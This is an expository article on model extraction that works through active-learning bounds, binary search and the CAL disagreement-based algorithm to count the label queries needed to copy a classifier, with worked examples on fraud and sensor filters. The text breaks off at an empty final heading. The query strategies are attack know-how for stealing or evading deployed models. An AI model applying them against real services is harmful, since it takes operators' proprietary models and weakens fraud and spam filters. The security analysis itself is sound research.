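# How many queries it takes to copy a classifier: label complexity bounds from active learning

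## Copying a classifier as a learning problem

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "accept" or "reject" for a card payment, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Companies often let outsiders use a classifier through an online interface while keeping its parameters and training data secret. Model extraction is the attempt to copy the classifier using only its answers. The attacker sends inputs, records the label returned for each, and trains a new classifier on the resulting pairs. The number of labels needed is a question for active learning, the branch of learning theory that studies algorithms that choose which examples to have labeled.

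Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) set out the modern form of the attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* and carried it out against models hosted by Amazon and BigML. They considered attackers with various motives, such as avoiding per-query fees or studying a spam or fraud filter offline to evade it. The attacks that needed the fewest queries used the confidence scores that the services returned with each label. A logistic regression with p features has p + 1 unknown parameters, so p + 1 queries with precise scores give enough equations to solve for all of them. An attacker who sees only labels can't set up these equations, and in that setting their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

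Extraction has since reached industrial scale. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) cites a February 2026 case in which Anthropic attributed roughly sixteen million exchanges with its Claude models, made through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three competing laboratories. Those exchanges contained whole texts, which reveal far more than a class label does. Extraction from labels alone is a narrower problem, but there is a theory that gives query counts before anyone runs an attack.

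### What counts as a copy

The victim model, f, is the deployed classifier the attacker wants to copy. With label-only access, the attacker can submit any input x and receives its predicted class, f(x), without a score or explanation. The attacker can use earlier answers to choose each new input. The basic theory also assumes that the victim always returns the same label for the same input.

Even unlimited access of this kind would not reveal everything inside the victim. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and return the highest-scoring class. Adding the same function to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves all the labels unchanged. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) therefore measures an extracted model's behavior by how often its labels match the victim's on inputs drawn from a specified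 distribution, and treats parameter recovery separately.

That agreement rate is the fidelity of the copy. If g is the copy and D is a probability distribution over inputs, then

fidelity = 1 − Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

A fidelity figure means little without the distribution D on which it is measured. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, point out that different attackers care about different distributions. An attacker who wants a free substitute cares about ordinary inputs, while one who wants to fool the victim cares about slightly altered ones. For this reason, Tramèr and colleagues reported disagreement both on a test set and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole feature space. The two can differ widely. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit model explanations, gives the example of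 a decision tree with branches that the test data never reach. Suppose one branch covers a quarter of the feature space but receives only one natural input in a thousand. A copy that gets this branch wrong and everything else right has a fidelity of 99.9 percent on natural inputs and 75 percent on uniform ones. Only a functionally equivalent copy, one that matches the victim on every possible input, has a fidelity of 100 percent on every distribution.

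Fidelity is also different from task accuracy, the rate at which a classifier gives the correct answer. A victim makes mistakes, and a faithful copy reproduces them. The two quantities do constrain each other. Let y be the correct label of x. Whenever the copy is wrong, either the victim is wrong on the same input or the copy and the victim disagree there, since a copy that agrees with a correct victim is itself correct. Adding the probabilities gives

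Pr[g(x) ≠ y] ≤ Pr[f(x) ≠ y] + Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)],

with all three probabilities taken under the same distribution. The copy's task error is at most the victim's error plus the disagreement. If the victim errs on 5 percent of inputs and the copy has a fidelity of 98 percent, the copy errs on at most 7 percent.

The inequality does not imply that an accurate copy has high fidelity. Two binary classifiers that each err on 5 percent of inputs disagree on 10 percent if their errors do not overlap. At that error rate, an attacker who reports that the copy is "as accurate as the original" has shown only that its fidelity is at least 90 percent. If a published extraction result gives only accuracy, readers cannot tell whether the attack reached a fidelity target of, say, 99 percent.

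### The attacker's class and the mismatch floor

The attacker picks the copy from a set of classifiers called the attacker's class, H. For example, H could be all linear classifiers on twenty features, or all decision trees with at most fifty nodes. A larger class is more likely to contain a classifier close to the victim, but searching it takes more labels.

The usual measure of the size of a class is its VC dimension, d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning two labels to those points, some member of the class produces exactly that assignment. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, thresholds on a line label every number below some cutoff "accept" and the rest "reject". They can give a single point either label, but given two points, they cannot reject the left one and accept the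 right one, so d = 1. Linear classifiers on p features with an adjustable offset have d = p + 1. Because VC dimension is defined for two labels, the main bounds on the number of queries needed for extraction apply to two-class victims, although the definition of fidelity works for any number of classes.

If the victim belongs to H, perfect fidelity is possible in principle, and learning theory calls this the realizable case. In practice the attacker often does not know what kind of model the victim is, or cannot train one as large. Then no member of H matches the victim exactly, and the case is misspecified. The mismatch floor, ν, is the smallest disagreement with the victim that any member of H achieves. If the victim is a neural network and the best linear classifier agrees with it on 97 percent of inputs, an attacker who fits linear classifiers has a mismatch floor of 0.03.

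The specification needs two more parameters. The first, ε, is the disagreement the attacker will tolerate above the floor ν, so the target fidelity is 1 − ν − ε, or 1 − ε in the realizable case. With ν = 0.03 and ε = 0.01, the target is 96 percent. The second, δ, is the probability of failure the attacker accepts, since an attack that relies on random inputs can fail by chance. The label complexity of a method is the number of victim labels that suffices to reach the target with probability at least 1 − δ.

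Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, defines label complexity as the number of calls to the labeling oracle, the party that supplies labels on request. In extraction, the oracle is the victim. Unlabeled inputs are not counted, so if an attacker collects a million emails and asks the victim about two hundred of them, the label count is two hundred. This measure suits extraction well because labels cost money and leave a trace in the victim's logs, while the victim's operator cannot see inputs that the attacker never sends. Unlabeled inputs are not free, though, and in some domains, such as medical scans or bank transactions, they may be harder to get than labels.

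### Why a learning algorithm is already an attack

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, defined the attack as a formal experiment. The experiment is set up with a class H and a way of measuring the error of a copy. A server holds some f from H. The attacker is given a description of H, but not f, and may send the server up to q inputs x, one at a time, receiving f(x) after each one. The attacker then outputs a copy, and the experiment succeeds if the copy's error is at most ε. An attack that succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ for every f in H is called an ε-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence 1 − δ.

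Their Observation 1 connects extraction with active learning. Suppose a learning algorithm can request the label of any input it constructs, and learns every member of H to error ε with probability 1 − δ from q(ε, δ) labels. Then there is an extraction attack with the same error, confidence and number of queries.

The proof is short. The attacker runs the learning algorithm, and whenever it requests a label, the attacker sends that input to the server and passes the answer back. The server returns f(x), just as the oracle in the learning problem would, so the algorithm's output carries the same guarantee and the number of queries is unchanged. Decades of results on learning from queries therefore apply to extraction. For instance, an algorithm of Kushilevitz and Mansour for Boolean decision trees becomes an attack whose query count is polynomial in the number of input bits, the number of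 nodes and 1/ε. Chandrasekaran and colleagues went on to test such attacks and to study servers that flip some labels.

Lower bounds for learning H also apply to copying, because an attack that succeeds against every classifier in H is a learning algorithm for H. If no algorithm can learn H from fewer than q labels, then no label-only attacker who knows only that the victim belongs to H can copy every classifier in H with fewer than q queries. This is a worst-case bound, so a particular victim may be easier to copy.

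Results borrowed this way can use different error measures. For linear classifiers, Chandrasekaran and colleagues use the geometric error, which is the distance between the unit vectors that define the copy and the victim. If D is the same in every direction, the disagreement equals the angle between the vectors divided by π, so a small geometric error of ε means a disagreement of about ε/3. If D is concentrated near the victim's boundary, the same small angle could produce a large disagreement. Converting a query count for geometric error into one for fidelity therefore requires an assumption about D.

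In *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, Wang and Dughmi (2026) compare three kinds of access, which differ in the inputs the attacker can use. A passive learner gets labels for inputs drawn at random from D. A pool-based learner has a stock of unlabeled inputs drawn from D and chooses which to send; each one sent is a pool query. The most powerful learner can send synthesized queries, also called membership queries, which can be any input, including those D would never produce.

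Chandrasekaran and colleagues modeled extraction with synthesized queries because an interface accepts any well-formed input and the attacker may know nothing about D. The simulation argument also works for a pool-based algorithm, but such an algorithm needs a supply of inputs from D before requesting any labels, and the attacker has to provide it because the server does not. Jagielski and colleagues, for example, assumed an attacker who uses part of a public collection of 1.3 million images as unlabeled data to copy a model trained on a billion proprietary images. If the attacker's inputs come from a different distribution D′, the guarantee holds for D′. Fidelity under D can then be lower by as much as the total variation distance between D and D′, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event.

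An attacker who synthesizes queries still needs some information about D, which the formal experiment can obscure. Wang and Dughmi observe that if the attacker has neither samples from D nor knowledge of it, an unfavorable D may put all its mass on inputs the attacker never queried, making the collected labels useless. Chandrasekaran and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using error measures, such as the geometric one, that do not depend on an unknown distribution. The difficulty remains when fidelity is measured under a stated D. In Gaikwad's model, D is used to measure the error and does not restrict the queries, so the attacker may query far from D but still has to know where D lies.

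### The cost of random queries

An attacker can draw inputs at random from D, have the classifier label all of them, and fit a member of H to the results. The number of labels this takes is the passive baseline, against which we measure attacks that choose their queries more carefully.

In the realizable case a short calculation gives its form. Suppose first that H is finite. A candidate that disagrees with the victim on more than a fraction ε of inputs survives one random label with probability below 1 − ε, and survives n of them with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The chance that any bad candidate survives is therefore at most |H| · e^(−εn), where |H| is the number of candidates. Setting this equal to δ and solving gives

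n = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A class of a thousand classifiers needs at most 991 random labels at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. After that many labels, with probability at least 95%, every candidate that still fits the data has an error rate of at most 1%.

Most classes of interest are infinite, but a class of VC dimension d can produce only about (en/d)^d different labelings of n given points. The logarithm of that number replaces ln |H|, which gives a baseline of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. Whether the factor log(1/ε) was necessary remained open for a long time, until Hanneke removed it with a different learning algorithm in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015). For estimates, d/ε up to logarithmic factors is enough.

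Misspecification makes random querying dearer. The sharpest result is that of Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* ("agnostic" is the learning theorists' word for the general setting in which the class need not contain the target). In the terms used here, they proved that n random labels suffice for a disagreement of at most

ν + C · ( √(ν(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n ),

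where C is a constant, and a matching lower bound shows that no method does better in the worst case except in the constant. To turn this into a label count, require each of the two terms after ν to be at most ε/2 and solve for n. The first gives a multiple of ν(d + log(1/δ))/ε² and the second a multiple of (d + log(1/δ))/ε. Together they come to

n of order (ν + ε)(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

When ν = 0, the bound reduces to the realizable baseline. The denominator is squared because the attacker has to compare two imperfect candidates. If one disagrees with the victim on a fraction ν of inputs and the other on ν + ε, the attacker estimates each fraction from n queries with a random error of about √(ν/n), which is smaller than ε only when n exceeds about ν/ε².

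With d = 10, and ignoring constants and the δ term, the realizable baseline at ε = 0.01 is 1,000 labels, and a floor of ν = 0.05 raises it to 6,000. At ε = 0.001, the same floor raises the baseline from 10,000 labels to 510,000. The multiplier is (ν + ε)/ε, so a modest floor matters much more to an attacker who wants a very small ε than to one who accepts a larger one.

These figures show how the number of labels scales and should not be taken as guarantees. The constant C in the theorem of Mathiasen and colleagues is 7 × 10⁸. With d = 10, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and no mismatch, using that value gives nearly a trillion labels. Such constants are by-products of the proof. The theorem's learning algorithm may also return a classifier outside H, but this does not matter to an attacker who only wants a working copy.

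Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote the same formula, d(ν + ε)/ε² up to logarithms, but use ν for the victim's error on its own task. That is the wrong quantity for fidelity, because the attacker is trying to match the victim's answers, including its mistakes. If a linear victim misclassifies 10 percent of its inputs, an attacker who fits linear classifiers still has a mismatch floor of zero.

A victim that always gives the same label to the same input can be easier to copy than the general agnostic theory suggests. That theory allows labels to be partly random, but a deployed classifier outside H is usually a fixed rule. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this case and shows that the number of queries needed depends on the diameter of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which two of its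 members differ. When the diameter is infinite, as it is for thresholds or linear classifiers on real-valued features, the number of queries still grows as 1/ε² in the worst case. When the diameter is a finite number K, it falls to roughly K^(1/3)/ε, leaving out the dependence on d and δ. The copy needs fewer queries because it memorizes the victim's label on every input already queried and uses the best-fitting member of H for the rest. This could help against a victim whose inputs are a few categorical fields with a limited number of combinations, but for most victims the 1/ε² baseline still applies.

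### Binary search on a line

Gaikwad's example of a fraud filter shows most clearly how choosing the queries can reduce the number needed. The filter computes a single risk score x between 0 and 1 and accepts a transaction if x is below a secret cutoff b. The attacker knows that the rule has this form but doesn't know b, so the case is realizable with d = 1.

An attacker who queries at random labels n scores drawn from D and places the copy's cutoff at the highest accepted one. The copy then disagrees with the victim only on scores between that point and b. This gap holds more than a fraction ε of the distribution only if all n draws missed the stretch of probability ε just below b, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Keeping that probability to at most δ = 0.05 takes 299 labels for ε = 0.01 and 29,956 for ε = 0.0001. Nearly all of these labels are redundant, because the labels nearest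 the cutoff already imply them.

An attacker who chooses queries can start in the middle, at x = 0.5 if D is uniform. If the filter accepts, b lies above 0.5 and the next query is 0.75; if it rejects, the next query is 0.25. Every label halves the interval that can still contain b, so after n labels its width is 2⁻ⁿ. Seven labels bring the width below 0.01, and fourteen bring it below 0.0001. This guarantee doesn't depend on a random sample, so it needs no failure probability δ.

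A pool-based attacker who knows nothing about D does almost as well. The attacker draws 299 unlabeled scores, sorts them, and runs the binary search over the sorted list. The victim's labels on the list must be a run of accepts followed by a run of rejects, which leaves 300 possibilities, and nine queries are enough to identify the correct one. The attacker then knows all 299 labels, so the guarantee for random queries applies unchanged.

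| How the attacker queries | Labels at ε = 0.01 | Labels at ε = 0.0001 | Further unlabeled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from D | 299 | 29,956 | none |
| Binary search in a pool from D | 9 | 15 | 290 and 29,941 |
| Binary search on synthesized inputs, D known | 7 | 14 | none |

Cutting the tolerated disagreement ε by a factor of 100 multiplies the number of labels random querying needs by 100, but adds only seven labels for an attacker who synthesizes queries. The saving is exponential because the attacker's label count grows with log(1/ε) rather than 1/ε. In the pool version, the number of unlabeled inputs grows with 1/ε even though the label count does not, and it reaches about 30,000 at the stricter setting.

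## Querying only where candidate models disagree

Binary search works on the fraud filter because its scores lie on a line, so each label determines the label of every score on one side of it. Inputs with twenty features have no such order. Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, traces the first general-purpose substitute to Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994). Their algorithm, called CAL after their initials, works with any class H the attacker uses. It uses only pool queries, and it behaves like binary search when binary search is possible for the class.

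### The algorithm of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner

The attacker keeps track of the version space, which is the set of classifiers in H that agree with every label seen so far. At the start this is all of H. The attacker then draws unlabeled inputs from D one at a time and treats each input x as follows:

1. If all the surviving classifiers give x the same label, skip x without querying the victim.
2. If at least two survivors differ on x, query the victim.
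3. After a query, delete every survivor that gave x the wrong label.

When the labels or the inputs run out, any survivor can serve as the copy.

In the realizable case, the attacker loses no information by skipping an input x on which all surviving classifiers agree. The victim f belongs to H and always agrees with its own labels, so it is always among the survivors, and the label they agree on must be f(x). After m inputs, the attacker therefore has the same version space as if it had queried all m. Any guarantee that holds for every classifier consistent with the labels of m random inputs also holds for CAL's copy, which usually takes fewer than m queries and never takes more.

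*Rates of Convergence in Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes CAL as the least one could expect of an active learner. CAL never requests a label it could infer, but it does not look for the most informative of the remaining inputs.

The argument fails if the victim lies outside H, because a single answer can then eliminate the candidate that best matches the victim. The attacker gets no warning, because at least one candidate always remains after a query, whichever label the victim returns.

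### A run on an interval

Suppose the victim is a sensor check that accepts a reading x between 0.40 and 0.70 and rejects everything else, and that D is uniform between 0 and 1. The attacker knows that the rule is an interval but doesn't know its ends, so H contains every interval, however short, and d = 2. The region of disagreement is the set of inputs on which at least two survivors differ.

| Input | Do survivors differ? | Label | Region of disagreement afterwards | Its probability |
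|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | yes | reject | all inputs not yet queried | 1 |
| 0.15 | yes | reject | all inputs not yet queried | 1 |
| 0.55 | yes | accept | 0.15 to 0.55, 0.55 to 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 0.08 | no | reject (inferred) | unchanged | 0.76 |
| 0.33 | yes | reject | 0.33 to 0.55, 0.55 to 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 0.74 | yes | reject | 0.33 to 0.55, 0.55 to 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 0.22 | no | reject (inferred) | unchanged | 0.41 |
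| 0.62 | yes | accept | 0.33 to 0.55, 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.34 |
| 0.58 | no | accept (inferred) | unchanged | 0.34 |
| 0.45 | yes | accept | 0.33 to 0.45, 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 0.83 | no | reject (inferred) | unchanged | 0.24 |
| 0.69 | yes | accept | 0.33 to 0.45, 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.17 |

The attacker has learned twelve labels from eight queries. The first two queries did not shrink the region, because a very short interval could still lie anywhere between the rejected inputs. The region began to shrink with the first "accept". From then on, the attacker was running two searches at once, one for each end of the interval.

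The last column also limits how often the copy can differ from the victim. Both are survivors, so they can differ only inside the region of disagreement, and the copy's fidelity is at least 83 percent whichever survivor the attacker picks. The attacker can estimate the region's probability from unlabeled inputs, so checking this guarantee needs no extra labels. An attacker can do much better than 83 percent by putting each end of the copy in the middle of its gap, which gives the interval from 0.39 to 0.715 and a fidelity of 97.5 percent.

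The first phase lasts until the attacker finds an accepted input, which takes about three queries on average if the victim's interval has width 0.3 and about a thousand if it has width 0.001. Hanneke works through this example in *Activized Learning* and finds that the region of disagreement then shrinks by a constant fraction every few labels. If the interval has zero width, the attacker never finds an accepted input and queries everything.

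### The disagreement coefficient

To predict the label count for other classes, one has to know how fast the region of disagreement shrinks as the survivors close in on the victim. Hanneke introduced a measure of this in 2007, the disagreement coefficient. The form given here is that of Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2015), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*. For a set V of classifiers, the region of disagreement is

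DIS(V) = {x : g(x) ≠ h(x) for some g and h in V}.

For a classifier h and a distance r between 0 and 1, the ball around h contains the members of H that differ from h on at most a fraction r of inputs:

B(h, r) = {g in H : Pr[g(x) ≠ h(x)] ≤ r}, with x drawn from D.

The disagreement coefficient of h is then

θ(r₀) = sup over r > r₀ of P(DIS(B(h, r))) / r,

or 1 if that supremum is smaller than 1. Here P is probability under D, and in the realizable case h is the victim f.

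Each classifier in the ball differs from the victim on at most a fraction r of inputs, but different classifiers can differ from it on different inputs. The region of disagreement contains all of those inputs, so the fraction it covers can be much larger than r, and θ is the largest ratio of that fraction to r. Under a uniform D, θ is 2 for the threshold and 4 for the interval in the run above.

The parameter r₀ excludes distances too small to matter. An attacker who tolerates a disagreement of ε doesn't need to distinguish between classifiers closer to the victim than that, so the bounds use θ(ε). Because a probability is at most 1, the ratio at distance r is at most 1/r, and so θ(ε) is at most 1/ε. Dividing ε by some factor multiplies θ(ε) by at most the same factor, so a rough choice of ε has little effect on an estimate.

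### From the coefficient to a label count

If at some point in the run every surviving candidate is within distance r of the victim, where r is larger than ε, then the region of disagreement has probability at most θr, by the definition of θ = θ(ε). CAL's queries are random draws from D restricted to that region.

The next goal is to delete every survivor whose distance from the victim exceeds r/2. Such a classifier differs from the victim only inside the region, since both are survivors. A random query in the region therefore exposes it with probability greater than

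(r/2) / (θr) = 1/(2θ).

If θ = 4 and r = 0.08, for instance, the candidates disagree on at most 32 percent of inputs, and each query has a more than one in eight chance of eliminating any given classifier that is more than 0.04 from the target. The one in eight bound doesn't depend on r, so halving r from 0.0008 to 0.0004 takes no more labels than halving it from 0.08 to 0.04.

What remains is a random-query problem with a tolerance of 1/(2θ) in place of ε. Putting that tolerance into the passive baseline, (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, gives a label count for one halving of order

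θ · (d log θ + log(1/δ′)),

where δ′ is the chance that this halving fails. Getting from distance 1 down to ε takes log₂(1/ε) halvings. If each may fail with probability δ/log₂(1/ε), the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. The total is of order

θ · log(1/ε) · (d log θ + log(log(1/ε)/δ)).

Hanneke proved this bound for CAL in 2011. Wiener and colleagues write log(eθ) instead of log θ so that the term does not vanish when θ = 1. The first θ arises because a random query in the region may not land where a bad candidate and the victim differ. The factor log(1/ε) counts the halvings, and the last term keeps the overall risk of failure at δ. The factor d log θ comes from having to eliminate all the bad candidates at once. The passive method that avoids the logarithm does not help here, because it guarantees only that the one classifier it outputs is good, while each halving needs every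 remaining candidate to be good.

The derivation treats the region as fixed during each halving. CAL shrinks it after every query and so does slightly better.

Counting queries input by input gives the same growth. After t random inputs, each surviving model disagrees with the victim on at most about a d/t fraction of inputs. The next input therefore falls in the region where surviving models disagree, and CAL queries it, with probability about θd/t. Summing these probabilities over the first d/ε inputs gives about θ · d · log(1/ε) queries.

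For the threshold, this count is nearly exact. The t-th score leads to a query only if it is the closest so far to the cutoff from below or from above. Each of the t scores is equally likely to be the closest from below, and likewise from above, so the chance of a query is at most 2/t. The table adds these chances over the pools used for binary search and compares the total with the general formula, with natural logarithms inside the bracket and the unknown leading constant set to 1.

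| Copying the threshold, δ = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 299 | 29,956 |
| General formula with constant 1 | 88 | 193 |
| CAL, average number of queries | at most 12 | at most 21 |
| Binary search in the pool | 9 | 15 |

CAL needs nearly as few queries as binary search, even though it takes the scores in random order. The formula is seven to nine times too high, but it predicts the right kind of growth.

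### Where the bound is loose

Much of the slack in the bound comes from using a single θ at every distance. For the interval of width 0.001 with ε = 0.0001, the ratio P(DIS(B(f, r)))/r reaches 1,000 when r is just above 0.001, so θ = 1,000, and the bound multiplies this by about 13 halvings. But the ratio is only 1 at r = 1, doubles with each halving until r falls below the width of the interval, and is at most 4 after that. Since each halving depends only on the ratio at its own distance, the ratios can be added instead, which gives about 1,040 rather than 13,300. This tighter bound requires computing the ratio at each distance.

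The bound also covers the worst of the remaining candidate models, but an attacker can choose a central one, like the midpoints used in the interval run.

Some of the label count is due to CAL itself, which treats all inputs in the region of disagreement alike, even if one label would rule out half the remaining candidates and another almost none. Hanneke notes in *Activized Learning* that an analysis by Dasgupta, which rates an input by how many pairs of well-separated candidates its label is certain to split, sometimes gives smaller label counts. Hanneke adds that later work mostly kept the disagreement approach because its algorithms are simple, θ is often easy to calculate, and the method extends to noisy labels.

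### When the saving disappears

If θ(ε) is of order 1/ε, the bound becomes (1/ε) · log(1/ε) · (d log(1/ε) + …), which is larger than the passive baseline. CAL does not need that many labels, since it never queries more inputs than it draws, but it loses its saving over passive learning. The region of disagreement still covers a constant fraction of all inputs when every remaining candidate is within ε of the victim, so the attacker keeps querying at nearly the same rate throughout.

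A better proof would not change this, because Hanneke shows in *Activized Learning* that CAL queries, on average, at least P(DIS(B(f, r)))/(2r) of the first 1/r inputs. If the disagreement region at r = ε has probability 1, the attacker queries on average at least half of the first 1/ε inputs. Heinzler (2025) states in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* that CAL improves on passive learning asymptotically only if θ(ε) grows more slowly than 1/ε.

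When θ levels off at a fixed value, CAL needs fewer labels once ε is small enough. Ignoring the bracketed terms, we compare θ · log₂(1/ε) with 1/ε. With θ = 4, both equal 16 at ε = 1/16, and CAL needs fewer labels when ε is smaller. For large θ, the two are equal near ε = 1/(θ log θ).

The bracketed terms make it lower. The last column of the table compares the full bound with a passive baseline of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, with d = 10, δ = 0.05 and all constants set to 1.

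| θ | ε below which θ · log₂(1/ε) < 1/ε | ε below which the full bound is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.0043 |
| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.00017 |
| 1,000 | 0.000073 | 0.0000091 |

This bound therefore guarantees a saving for an attacker who wants 99 percent fidelity (ε = 0.01) if θ is 4, but not if it is 10. At θ = 100, the target must be stricter than 99.9 percent for the bound to guarantee a saving. Because the bound is loose, CAL may still save labels where no saving is guaranteed.

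### Counting the labels that matter

The bound contains the product of θ and d, which can count the same difficulty twice. Wiener and colleagues replace this product with the version space compression set size, n̂. This is the size of the smallest subset of a labeled sample that leaves the same version space as the whole sample. In the interval run, the labels at 0.33, 0.45, 0.69 and 0.74 leave the same version space as all twelve labels, so n̂ = 4, while CAL used eight queries.

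CAL always uses at least n̂ queries, because the labels it obtains are enough to determine the version space. The upper limit comes from an argument like the one for random queries against a finite class. After m inputs, n̂ of the labels determine the region of disagreement, and none of the other m − n̂ inputs lies in that region, since the attacker already knows their labels. The probability that m − n̂ random inputs all miss a region of probability p is (1 − p)^(m − n̂). There are at most as many regions to consider as ways to choose n̂ inputs from m, and this number replaces |H| in the earlier calculation.

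The region therefore has probability at most about n̂ · log(m)/m, and summing this over the inputs gives roughly n̂ · log²(m) queries. The VC dimension now affects the bound only through m, the number of inputs needed to reach ε, so it appears only inside logarithms.

Wiener and colleagues show the gain for a victim that accepts inputs in any of k separate intervals. When the intervals and the gaps between them are equally wide, d = 2k and θ is about 4k, so the older bound grows with k². But once the sample contains an input from every interval and every gap, two labels per endpoint, one on each side, are enough, so n̂ is at most 4k. With ten intervals, θ · d is about 800 and n̂ is at most 40.

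For rules that accept an input when each of k independent features lies in its own range, the new analysis reduces the dependence on k from k³ log²(k) to k log²(k). If such a rule accepts at least a fixed fraction of inputs, no active learner can improve on CAL in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

With this refinement, exponential savings are still impossible wherever θ ruled them out. Wiener and colleagues prove that n̂ and θ are within a factor of about d of each other, up to logarithms. When the passive baseline is of order 1/ε, CAL's label count grows as a power of log(1/ε) exactly when θ does, and exactly when n̂ grows as a power of log(m).

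The theorem also does not give usable absolute numbers. For the threshold and 299 inputs, its explicit constants yield about 7,400 queries, far more than the number of inputs. An attacker also cannot compute n̂ in advance for the real victim, because it depends on the victim's labels. In practice, the attacker can instead pick stand-in victims from H, run CAL against them offline, and count the queries.

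### What running the method requires

CAL can work with an infinite version space because it doesn't need to list the classifiers in it. The attacker stores only the labels obtained so far and one classifier that fits them. For each new input, the attacker checks whether another classifier in H fits all those labels but gives the input the opposite label from the stored classifier. If one exists, the version space contains classifiers that disagree on that input.

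How hard it is to check whether candidate models disagree on an input depends on H. For intervals, it means comparing the input with four stored numbers. For linear classifiers, it means solving a linear program, which standard software does quickly. For neural networks, it can be intractable. Even with three threshold units, deciding whether any choice of weights fits a given set of labels is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2014) devotes a chapter to surrogate losses, which replace the count of errors with a smoother quantity that is easier to minimize.

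The attacker must also solve this problem once for every input drawn, including those that CAL skips. With d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, that is on the order of 100,000 times, however few labels the attacker requests. Queries become rarer as the region of disagreement shrinks. When its probability is 0.001, the attacker examines about a thousand inputs for each query. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, assume an unlimited supply of unlabeled inputs, as most of this theory does, and leave open how many their methods need.

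With a large model, an attacker can train a handful of networks on the labels so far and query the inputs on which they differ. This takes little computation, but the guarantee no longer holds. A few trained networks are a tiny sample of the version space, and they may all agree on an input where another model in that space, possibly the victim, disagrees. The attacker then skips an input that needed a query and may infer the wrong label for it. The networks can also agree almost everywhere and still share a mistake, so their agreement is no longer evidence of fidelity.

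## Finding the disagreement coefficient for a model type and input distribution

Most of the uncertainty in an estimate of CAL's label count comes from the disagreement coefficient θ. The attacker chooses ε and δ, and the VC dimension d follows from the class H. But θ depends on H, the input distribution D and the victim, and it can be anywhere from 1 to 1/ε.

The definition is easier to use one input at a time. Take the victim f and an input x, and look for the member of H that gives x the opposite label while disagreeing with f as little as possible elsewhere. Its disagreement with f is the *flip distance* of x. If two classifiers in the ball B(f, r) differ on x, one of them differs from f there, so the region of disagreement of the ball consists of the inputs whose flip distance is at most r. Therefore

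θ(ε) = the largest value, over all r > ε, of Pr[flip distance of x ≤ r] / r,

or 1 if that is larger. A small flip distance means that a candidate can get x wrong and almost everything else right, so other labels say little about x. θ is large when many inputs are like this.

### Thresholds and intervals

Flipping the label of x requires moving the cutoff past x, which also flips every label in between. The flip distance is therefore the probability under D of the interval between x and the cutoff. Inputs with a flip distance of at most r form a strip of probability r on each side of the cutoff, so the ratio is 2r/r and θ = 2. This holds for every continuous D because the calculation uses only probabilities, not the scores themselves.

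Now suppose that the victim accepts an interval of probability w, and that H contains every interval. A candidate can flip an input outside the victim's interval in two ways. It can stretch the interval out to x, which costs the probability in between. Or it can drop the victim's interval and accept a tiny one around x instead, which costs w however far away x is. For small r only the first way matters, and strips on both sides of both ends give a ratio of up to 4. Once r reaches w, every input has a flip distance of at most r, and the ratio jumps to 1/w. For ε below w, then,

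θ = max(4, 1/w).

Lecture notes from the University of Washington list θ = ∞ for intervals. This is the worst case over all victims, since θ grows without bound as w shrinks to zero.

A victim that flags rare events therefore has a large θ. For example, θ is 100 for a filter that flags 1 percent of inputs and 10,000 for one that flags one in ten thousand. Even so, a copy that never flags anything agrees with the first filter on 99 percent of inputs, without using any labels. The attacker needs labels only to reach higher agreement than that, which requires finding inputs that the filter flags.

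As with the interval of width 0.001 earlier, the general formula overstates how many labels this search needs. With w = 0.01, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, it gives about 16,400 labels, compared with about 5,000 for the passive baseline. When run on a pool of 5,000 inputs, CAL uses about 100 labels on average to find the first flagged input and about 16 more on the rest of the pool.

An attacker who has one flagged input, such as a blocked payment, doesn't need to search for one. H shrinks to the intervals that contain this input, so they all overlap the victim's interval, and θ falls to at most 4. Knowing only the minimum length of the victim's interval helps much less. For scores between 0 and 1 and intervals of length at least 0.01, a calculation by Hanneke and Yang implies that the largest θ over all input distributions is between 200 and 202.

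A class that is too large raises the disagreement coefficient more than a rare event does. If the victim accepts one interval and the attacker's class allows two, a candidate can keep the victim's interval and add a tiny second one around any x, so every flip distance is zero and θ(ε) = 1/ε. The attacker may do better to start with the smallest plausible class, but then has to use some labels on random inputs to check that the class fits the victim.

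### Linear classifiers on a sphere

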